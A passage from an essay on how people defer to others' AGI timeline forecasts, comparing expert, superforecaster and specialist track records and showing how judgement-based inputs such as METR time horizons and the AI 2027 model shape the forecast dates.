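The third worry was that people would defer badly and never notice. Deference is confusing, and if people never describe how they defer, nothing prompts them to check whether it makes sense. One commenter on the 2022 post described a person who throws out their own model and adopts the estimate of someone smarter. The new number may well be more accurate, but the person no longer has a model for judging which events should change it. Another commenter hoped Clarke's survey would find cycles, in which two people defer to each other.

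### Consensus and its critics

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who was working on decision theory for AI safety in 2016, wrote in *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025) that most resources for reducing existential risk rest on a presumption that AGI will arrive within a decade. He thought this consensus was somewhat overconfident and "somewhat unreal", because fewer people held the view independently than seemed to.

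His explanation starts with reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction. When he brings it up, people often object, and when he answers the objection, they stay uncomfortable until they think of another. He suspects that many of them oppose it because other people do, and are embarrassed to admit it. He thinks people are usually right to go along with society's strong moral judgments on questions they haven't thought about. But inventing reasons afterwards makes it look as though many people have considered the matter and reached the same conclusion.

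Something similar can happen with timelines. If someone expects AGI by 2031 because two forecasters do, but defends the date by citing benchmarks, a critic who shows that the benchmarks are misleading probably won't change that person's mind. The person can offer another argument or assume that the experts have an answer. The critic also hasn't engaged with the two forecasters, who may not know that anyone has challenged them. Benson-Tilsen wanted to criticize a particular person's stated position, and complained that he was instead attacking an "amorphous unaccountable ooze".

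He thought hidden deference had already led to one serious mistake. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky's influence led people working on AI risk to put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. This history is debatable, but the mechanism is the one in the formula. If 20 researchers follow Yudkowsky, they all neglect whatever he neglects, whereas they would be unlikely to all neglect the same approach if they chose their projects independently.

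### Saying whom you defer to

Clarke and Benson-Tilsen recommend similar remedies. People who haven't formed their own view should say whose view they are using and how, instead of just giving a median. Clarke suggests saying, for example, that you defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that you have no independent view and "honestly don't know who to defer to". He also suggests that anyone who asks for a timeline should ask how the person arrived at it. Benson-Tilsen would like people to say, for example, that they think AGI is coming soon mainly because Alice and Bob say so.

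If all four people at the conference had named the report as their source, the student would have counted it once and stopped at 50%. He could also have checked whether the forecaster believed what they attributed to her, and whether she still did.

People who have their own view can report it before adjusting for other people's views. A student could say, "20% from what I've looked at, and 40% once I count the forecasters." The 20% may still include some deference, since the two numbers are hard to keep separate.

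A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post worried that people who only name their source would stop offering arguments for others to test. The commenter proposed that people admit the real cause of their belief, then give the best argument for it. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and thought most people could learn to do this if nobody expected them to have thought everything through for themselves.

Disclosure stops people from counting the same evidence too many times, but it doesn't produce any new evidence. Getting more evidence requires some people to form opinions before they hear the famous ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their 2021 review that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges couldn't copy their elders. A research group could likewise have everyone write down a timeline before discussing the latest AI Futures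 update, and have its most respected member speak last.

### Was the mistake to defer at all?

Benson-Tilsen's main example was Yudkowsky, whom Benson-Tilsen called the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI. People could have kept deferring to him, Benson-Tilsen wrote, if they had said they were doing so. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer on decision theory and AI risk, objected that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments had looked like obvious mistakes at the time, including his belief that a small team could win a race to build safe AGI. Dai had argued against them then. He accepted that nobody can be an expert on everything, but thought that people planning to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on its central questions first.

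Benson-Tilsen answered that newcomers can't become experts on even one of these questions, because that takes at least a career. He also denied that he was defending the deference to Yudkowsky. He had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer, and had chosen the example to show that deferring went badly even when the person deferred to was the best available. But since individuals, funders and whole fields will always defer to some extent, he wanted ways to reduce the damage besides deferring less.

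Dai conceded that he had partly misunderstood the post, but said its sentence about not having to stop deferring was a reason. He also thought Benson-Tilsen had left out an option. A newcomer could learn the background from Yudkowsky's writings, which Dai thought were good, and still look for missing considerations and judge the strategy independently. That is much less work than starting from nothing, and someone who will never know as much as Yudkowsky can still do it.

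Dai has the better argument about this example. If Benson-Tilsen had said in 2016 that he worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did, his listeners would have had a more accurate idea of how much support the approach had, but he would still have been working on decision theory. Disclosure mostly helps other people, and it helps the person deferring only if somebody responds with a good criticism. So a funder who turns down slow projects because they expect AGI soon should examine the case for that date, even if they openly credit it to someone else. Dai's standard would be unreasonable for a nurse considering a change of career, who would do well to follow Benson-Tilsen's remedy and say whose date she is relying on.

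Dai also asked why so many capable people had deferred to Yudkowsky, and wondered whether one reason was that he had founded the organisation that paid some of them. Benson-Tilsen said being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. He thought people naturally want to defer, partly because it helps them agree with their group about what matters.

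## When is it reasonable to defer on timelines, and to whom?

Deferring without saying so mostly misleads other people. Someone who says where their date came from, and only wants an accurate one for their own plans, has a good case for taking it from somebody who knows more. But it is hard to work out who knows more about timelines.

### The case for deferring almost completely

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that on nearly every question, you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as you.

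In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about a tree. After they have told each other everything they noticed, Adam thinks there's an 80% chance it's an oak and Beatrice thinks there's a 40% chance. An outsider who knows only these two numbers should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since neither has reason to think the other is the one making the mistake.

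We can measure what they gain with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, which averages 0.20, while their split estimate of 60% scores 0.16. If it isn't an oak, they average 0.40 and 60% scores 0.36. Either way, splitting the difference beats their average score by 0.04. Adam may want to move back towards 80% because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, but he already used the leaves to reach 80%, so he would be counting them twice.

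The argument for deferring is stronger for most people, because they aren't the peers of Ajeya Cotra or Daniel Kokotajlo on timelines. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, checking the sundial adds no information about the time. By the same reasoning, a layperson should adopt the expert's estimate instead of averaging it with their own.

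He also asks people who think the experts are biased, "How are you better?" Someone who says that AI company employees exaggerate because they own shares may be right, but that makes the employees less reliable without making the critic's own guess any better.

Some evidence suggests that aggregate forecasts are more accurate than individual ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part. On the 38 questions that have since resolved, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. A lay reader who prefers their own guess to the tournament median should therefore expect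 to do much worse. However, most of these questions weren't about AI, and the median didn't clearly beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds instead that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" and isn't added to them, as Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. You are justified in treating someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that believing them is more likely than working it out yourself to give you beliefs that survive your own later reflection. Zagzebski thinks even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense.

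The student who raised his probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 40% because forecasters he trusted said 50% still gave weight to his own reasons. If he had treated the forecasters as authorities in Zagzebski's sense, he would have set those reasons aside and said 50%.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects that this gives strange results when the authority and the other person already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. The student and the forecasters might both expect AGI soon because AI systems keep completing longer tasks. He would then have to drop that reason and expect AGI soon only because the forecasters do. His date would stay the same, but he would understand less about it. He would also discard anything he knew that they didn't, which seems wrong if he works at an AI company.

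Baril suspects that some people live better if they work out important beliefs for themselves, especially moral and religious ones. That may be true, but it's a weak reason to work out a date for yourself. A more serious problem is that Lewis and Zagzebski assume you can tell who the authorities are.

### When the experts disagree

Lewis suggests finding the people best placed to answer a question and believing whatever they agree on. If they don't agree, you should have little confidence in any answer.

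Forecasters disagree widely about timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster 2047. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The experts also disagree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty.

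Even the 2050 figure can mislead someone who defers to it, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. The question also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. The institute itself has misreported a forecast with this kind of wording. Its report presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, when panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like that scenario. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed out the error in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

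Choosing the experts already requires some judgement about AI. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s wondering whether a vastly more powerful explosive is coming. Explosives experts would have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know whom to ask, you had to know that the question was about physics. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI mostly depends on how fast AI can automate its own development will want to ask people inside the companies, while someone who thinks it depends on how new technologies spread through an economy will prefer to ask economists.

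The March 2026 essayist who had considered choosing a forecaster by rolling a die also argued that no choice of whom to defer to is neutral. Deferring to superforecasters means valuing calibration, deferring to company leaders means valuing inside information, and deferring to the typical LessWrong user means trusting that community's way of reasoning.

Averaging the forecasts would work better than rolling a die to pick one. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the essayist has no idea which is best. Adopting one at random gives an expected Brier score of about 0.36, whether or not AGI arrives by then. Adopting their average of 50% gives a better score of 0.25. Rolling the die would also lead the essayist to plan a whole career around one forecaster's date, even though AGI could arrive early or late.

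The essayist gave up the die for other reasons. People who follow a forecaster blindly can't react to new evidence, they contribute to groupthink, and they make surveys and prediction markets less useful, since both rely on participants thinking independently. The essayist also thought that to do useful work, people need to understand why experts believe what they do.

That last reason seems the best one for an individual. If AGI comes soon because AI is automating AI research, a safety researcher may have only a few months to study the most dangerous systems. If it comes from ten years of steady improvements, the researcher has time to learn from weaker ones. The date alone doesn't tell the researcher which to prepare for. The worry about new evidence is less convincing, since forecasters such as AI Futures publish updates every few months and a follower can read them.

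The other two reasons are about the group. Lewis accepts that modesty can be "parasitic", since nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. A commenter on the forum version of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight in turn, each person mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. The more people relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If everyone counts the average and their own observation equally, the first person's observation still makes up about 11% of the average after a hundred guesses, compared with 1% if nobody defers. This is a reason for some people to work out their own timelines and report them, but it doesn't mean they should plan their lives around the result.

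### Comparing the candidates

People who defer on timelines usually choose from five groups, which differ in what they know and in what might bias them.

| Group | Useful knowledge | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Company insiders | Unreleased models and internal data | Early dates attract investment, and many insiders own shares |
| AI researchers | How current methods work and where they fail | Many have thought little about forecasting |
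| Superforecasters | How to use base rates and give calibrated probabilities | Selected on short-range questions, often about geopolitics |
| Prediction platforms | Whatever a large crowd of forecasters has noticed | On Metaculus, forecasters have no money at stake |
| Specialist forecasters | Detailed models, and often contacts at the companies | Some are known for a particular scenario |

AI company leaders have an obvious reason to state early dates. One Effective Altruism Forum user compared them to Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. Another replied that it seems reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. Both have a point, and it helps to separate what a company has measured from what its chief executive predicts.

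Recent events are a reason to take the measurements seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team hadn't expected the roughly twofold acceleration that its November report found at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before the report, so anyone who believed the company would have been closer.

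But internal data doesn't all support the early forecasts. Naam also relies on it to argue against them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. So the advice to defer to insiders doesn't settle very much unless it specifies which company and which measurement to trust.

AI researchers know more about the technology than most people, but their forecasts are sometimes hard to reconcile. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave a 25% chance of AI that could do all tasks better than a human by 2032, but didn't give a 50% chance of all jobs being automated until 2116. People may prefer humans in some jobs, such as the priesthood, but that hardly explains so long a gap. Presumably many respondents hadn't thought about the questions for long.

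A LessWrong user argued that superforecasters' views on AI should have almost no influence on anyone else's. The user would defer to people with a good record in exactly the relevant field, people from a field that strongly selects for being right (such as mathematics), people whose arguments repeatedly hold up, and honest people who are much smarter than the user. The user thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI. Someone replied that nobody has a proven record across capabilities, regulation and the spread of technology, all of which affect timelines. They also warned that the lack of a clear expert doesn't mean your own view deserves much more weight, and that most people who ignore superforecasters are worse guides to AI, even if superforecasters are poor ones.

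### The scores so far

In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
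| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on the four results, but their advantage is easy to overstate. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the results were independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which probably explains most of the outcome in all four cases. Counting them as a single result gives about 2.5 to 1. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

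Later forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel were also too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. That makes the miss look less dramatic, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

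The following spring, AI again progressed faster than experts expected. They predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The specialists erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, though its annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at roughly $20 billion against $18 billion.

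The authors graded themselves, and some of their choices affected the result. They averaged over categories of prediction because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. The individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The figure for time horizons depends on which of their 2025 curves they use. Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. They disclosed all of this and chose the less flattering average. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the overall pace now looked more like 75%.

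Insiders' forecasts have had less scrutiny. In June 2026 a forum user scored *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The user marked him wrong for predicting that American companies would keep a lasting lead through proprietary algorithms, since the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. His forecast of AGI by 2027 was still open. This is one person's assessment of one forecaster, and there seems to be no systematic record of what company employees predicted. Prediction platforms have scored many questions, but the AGI questions people quote from them haven't resolved.

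### What the scores say about a later date

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that adopting the AGI date of whoever best predicted 2025 doesn't work. It covers 421 people who predicted at the start of 2025 what AI would achieve that year. Their median was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and within about 20 percentage points on the others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion.

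People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results almost as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Cotra, who came third overall, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. These errors point in opposite directions, so it's hard to tell from them whether she should move her AGI date earlier or later.

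The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' short-range accuracy and how much long-term existential risk they expected.

A result can only favour one forecaster over another if they gave it different probabilities. Next year's benchmark scores might therefore not help you choose between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. The two could make identical predictions about those scores and still disagree by more than a decade about AGI, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close it is.

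Even questions about AGI itself may not help much in deciding whom to defer to. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. People with late dates therefore can't earn much credit from a few years without AGI, even if they turn out to be right.

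Short-range scores can still identify people who don't understand what is happening now. A group that repeatedly gives less than 10% to things that then happen is missing something, and its date for AGI is probably too late for the same reason. The scores are least useful for distinguishing between well-informed people who agree about the present. They can also mislead when a trend changes. In February, AI Futures used its 65% figure to stretch the timeline of its scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought METR's estimate put AI's contribution to speeding up research five months ahead of the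 scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but someone who had relaxed because progress was slower than in the scenario would have been badly surprised.

### How much the choice matters

Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" moved later, while forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier over roughly the same period. The project reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that timelines had shortened slightly further.

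A student who deferred to Metaculus would have felt a little more relaxed about starting a PhD that summer, and one who deferred to Kokotajlo would have felt more rushed. Both had access to the same public news. The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other because they were for different milestones, but a student who thinks of both as forecasts of "AGI" wouldn't notice the difference.

Given the records above, the specialists seem the best guides to what AI will be able to do in the next two or three years. They pay the closest attention, publish their reasons and check their own mistakes. They are less authoritative on how AI will change the wider world, where nobody has much of a track record. Someone who wants a single distribution could base the early part on the specialists' forecasts and use the broader panels to decide how much probability to leave for the 2040s and later. This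 weighting is a judgement, and someone who trusts Erdil's arguments would choose a different one.

### Deferring while understanding the reasons

The essayist came to favour "mindful" deferring, which means learning the arguments while still giving a lot of weight to people who know more. For difficult cases, Lewis suggests a version of this in which you work out for yourself which considerations matter and how they fit together, then defer to experts on how much weight each should get.

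Suppose the student tries this with Kokotajlo's April update. He learns that the date moved partly because METR's measurements showed faster growth, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The student accepts the measurements but thinks three years was about right. He can keep Kokotajlo's date anyway, in which case his understanding hasn't affected it, or change the date, in which case he is no longer deferring on the weights.

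Lewis would tell the student to keep the date, or move it very slightly, because his is only one opinion and not a very informed one. That seems right when the experts agree. But Lifland and Kokotajlo often disagree, and then he has to decide how much weight to give each of them. If he trusts Lifland more because Lifland's view of computing power makes more sense to him, as Scott Alexander partly does, he is judging the argument himself. As he learns more, his weights depend more on his own opinion of the arguments, until deferring to the right people is nearly the same as having his own view.

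The middle position isn't stable, but leaving it is a problem only if his confidence grows faster than his understanding. He can check this by writing down, before he reads the next update, which way he expects the forecast to move and roughly how far. Someone who had followed the AI Futures model could have read METR's report in November and guessed that the authors' dates would move sharply earlier, while a person who had only memorized "mid-2028" would have had to wait for the post.

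## Where does gut feel enter a timeline forecast?

Several of the inputs to a published forecast are guesses, as the forecasters usually admit. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which explains the model behind the group's dates, says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". A gut-feel forecast is a forecast, or an input to one, that comes from intuition and that the forecaster can't derive from stated evidence. By that definition, nearly every AI timeline is partly gut feel, including those produced by simulations. It is useful to find out how far the guesses move the date.

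Most near-term forecasts extend a trend until it reaches a level that the forecaster counts as arrival. This takes five inputs.

| Input | Measured or judged |
|---|---|
| Where the trend stands now | Measured, with wide error bars |
| How fast it will grow | Past rate measured, future rate judged |
| The level that counts as arrival | Judged |
| The gap between benchmark tasks and real work | Measured in a few areas, otherwise judged |
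| The final adjustment for whatever the model leaves out | Judged |

### From 16 hours to a year

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons. It put the model's horizon at a 50% success rate at "at least 16 hours". Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will be able to automate coding once that horizon reaches a year of human work, or about 2,000 hours. The calculation is:

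months to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

A year of work is 125 times as long as 16 hours, which is almost exactly seven doublings. Another forecaster might think the horizon has to reach three years, or 6,000 hours, which takes about 8.6 doublings. Counting from May 2026, they get these dates:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
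|---|---|---|
| One year | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| Three years | 34 months (March 2029) | 60 months (May 2031) |

The earliest and latest dates are 32 months apart, although both forecasters started from the same measurement.

That measurement is also shaky. To get a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It has the AI attempt the same tasks, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos was the first model in that range. So the starting value is a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure. If the true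 figure was 32 hours, every date in the table should be earlier by one doubling time, four or seven months.

Horizons well inside the range have wide error bars too. In a METR (2026) note, one of the main time-horizon researchers listed the limitations of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, or about 14 months of progress at the faster rate. The researcher had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

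Some judgement also goes into the measurements. METR's method of averaging human times makes tasks about 1.25 times shorter than an ordinary average would, but this is only a third of a doubling. A colleague of the researcher raised a more serious problem, which is that METR has no human times for most of its longer tasks and relies on estimates. If those estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

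Whether a forecaster uses a doubling time of four months or seven depends mostly on which years of data they rely on. METR's long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months, but growth has been faster since 2024. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. About three months earlier, Kokotajlo had thought growth was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. He reasoned that companies had recently scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that can be scored, and couldn't keep scaling it up at the same pace. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time because of the new data, but he couldn't tell from that data how long the fast growth would last.

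There is even less evidence about what time horizon would count as arrival. METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work together. The METR researcher asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. No task in the set involves exchanges with a human, so the measurements can't be used to tell which. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take nearly three and a half years at the faster rate.

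The forecaster also has to pick a success rate. Kokotajlo requires an 80% horizon, and the early version of Mythos had an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting from there, a one-year horizon is 37 months away instead of 28 at the faster growth rate, and 65 instead of 49 at the slower one.

### What a benchmark leaves out

The instructions for METR's tasks contain everything a person new to the project would need, and a computer can score the results. In most jobs, people rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of how their workplace operates. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring considered the whole result instead of only automatic tests. METR also warns that a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between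 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at about a third.

The gap is very large in some areas. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both double every four months, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind. The METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* points out that AI can also be far ahead of its software horizon, since it can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

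A forecaster predicting when coding will be automated can perhaps ignore coffee. But the AI Futures Project cares about coding because it expects automated coding to speed up AI research, and a time horizon doesn't convert easily into a speedup. According to the METR researcher, the conversion would require detailed records of how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves. An AI that needs half as many interventions doesn't necessarily save half the labour, because its remaining mistakes are probably harder to fix.

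### How AI Futures combines a model with judgement

The AI Futures model starts with the same calculation and then adjusts the trend. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow, which would delay progress, while AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. The argument for this is that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. The model runs many simulations with different values for these inputs to produce a distribution of dates.

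Forecasters have little data on how much easier each doubling gets, so they rely on judgement. The METR researcher noted that changing this one parameter can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. When Kokotajlo removed the effect and kept his other inputs the same, his date moved five years later, to 2034.

The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085, a change that might matter more than the median to someone deciding whether to fund a thirty-year project. He thought the model probably had mistakes he hadn't found and might understate the difficulty of getting enough training data. He had also put his date later than the *AI 2027* model's, at 2030 instead of December 2028,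 and was glad he had.

Kokotajlo's intuition gave an earlier date than his model. He felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He decided that this intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, but still gave the intuition some weight. He also considered AI companies' revenue, which pointed to the early 2030s, and some private information that pointed to earlier dates. He kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. Readers can see what he changed, but they couldn't derive 9% and 6% from the reasons he listed.

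In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Kokotajlo to cut the required horizon in the forecasting model from three years to one. That input is a matter of judgment. How well an AI system works in practice is evidence about how good an AI has to be, but no measurement of Opus 4.6 implies a figure of one year.

Kokotajlo's cut in the requirement from three years to one explains only part of the move in his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The cut saves about 1.6 doublings, which is six months at his new doubling time and nine at his old one. It probably saved less in the full model, where later doublings tend to be quicker. Lifland, who made no such cut, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Faster measured progress and the shorter doubling times that both men chose in response probably explain most of Kokotajlo's change. A reader who knew only about the lower requirement, or only about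 METR's new data, could misjudge how much of that change was gut feel.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

The model behind the original *AI 2027* scenario relied even more on guesses. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), examines the code and written explanation for how the model predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Such an AI could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The two main forecasters differed by a factor of 80 on the horizon this would require. Lifland chose 10 years and his colleague chose 1.5 months.

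titotal's main objection was to a curve that got about 40% of the probability. On this curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter where it starts. titotal pointed out that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a requirement of a trillion years before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved out to 2035, but the single most likely date was still the middle of 2026. On such a curve, the forecast depends heavily on the 10% and hardly at all on the measured starting point, yet the forecasters had given the 10% no range and barely any justification.

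titotal also showed how little the data could do to pick the right curve. There were 11 data points. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted them about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never, and titotal endorsed none of them.

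titotal also criticised how the forecast was presented. The written explanation described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would reach the level of the best humans. But the code took that date directly from the forecasters' estimates, some of which were very different from the fitted curve. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised because the estimates did appear in a table, but still thought the explanation gave the wrong impression.

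Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model properly, and dropped one of their arguments for the curve. But they defended the use of guesses, arguing that a model restricted to measured inputs would have to ignore many factors that affect the date. They also called their model the "least bad" one available. In a later comment, Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit what he already believed, but had probably done so to some extent. When the model came out, he hadn't considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on debatable choices of inputs. After the critique he thought he might add one, but hesitated because he feared some readers would then think the forecast was useless.

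One commenter distinguished two kinds of evidence that readers could easily confuse. A straightforward extrapolation of an existing trend is evidence even if you know nothing about who made it. If forecasters choose a curve because its date feels right, readers mainly learn that some well-informed people find the date plausible. The commenter gave that opinion some weight and the equations almost none. Another commenter thought the model was best understood as a check that the authors' expectations didn't obviously contradict reasonable assumptions. This seems too weak, because the model did change their minds. Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 largely because of it.

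*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that curves match past data. That may be fair, but titotal found a real problem by running the model backwards. The model implied that AI research was already going 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

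The authors largely conceded this point in their replacement model of December 2025. With its inputs set to their middle values, the new model gave a date of December 2031 for the superhuman coder, about five years later than the old model's. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Only 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from the authors thinking harder about facts they already had. They have since moved their dates earlier again, but the evidence for that change didn't exist when they drew the original curve, so it can't justify the curve.

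### Biological anchors

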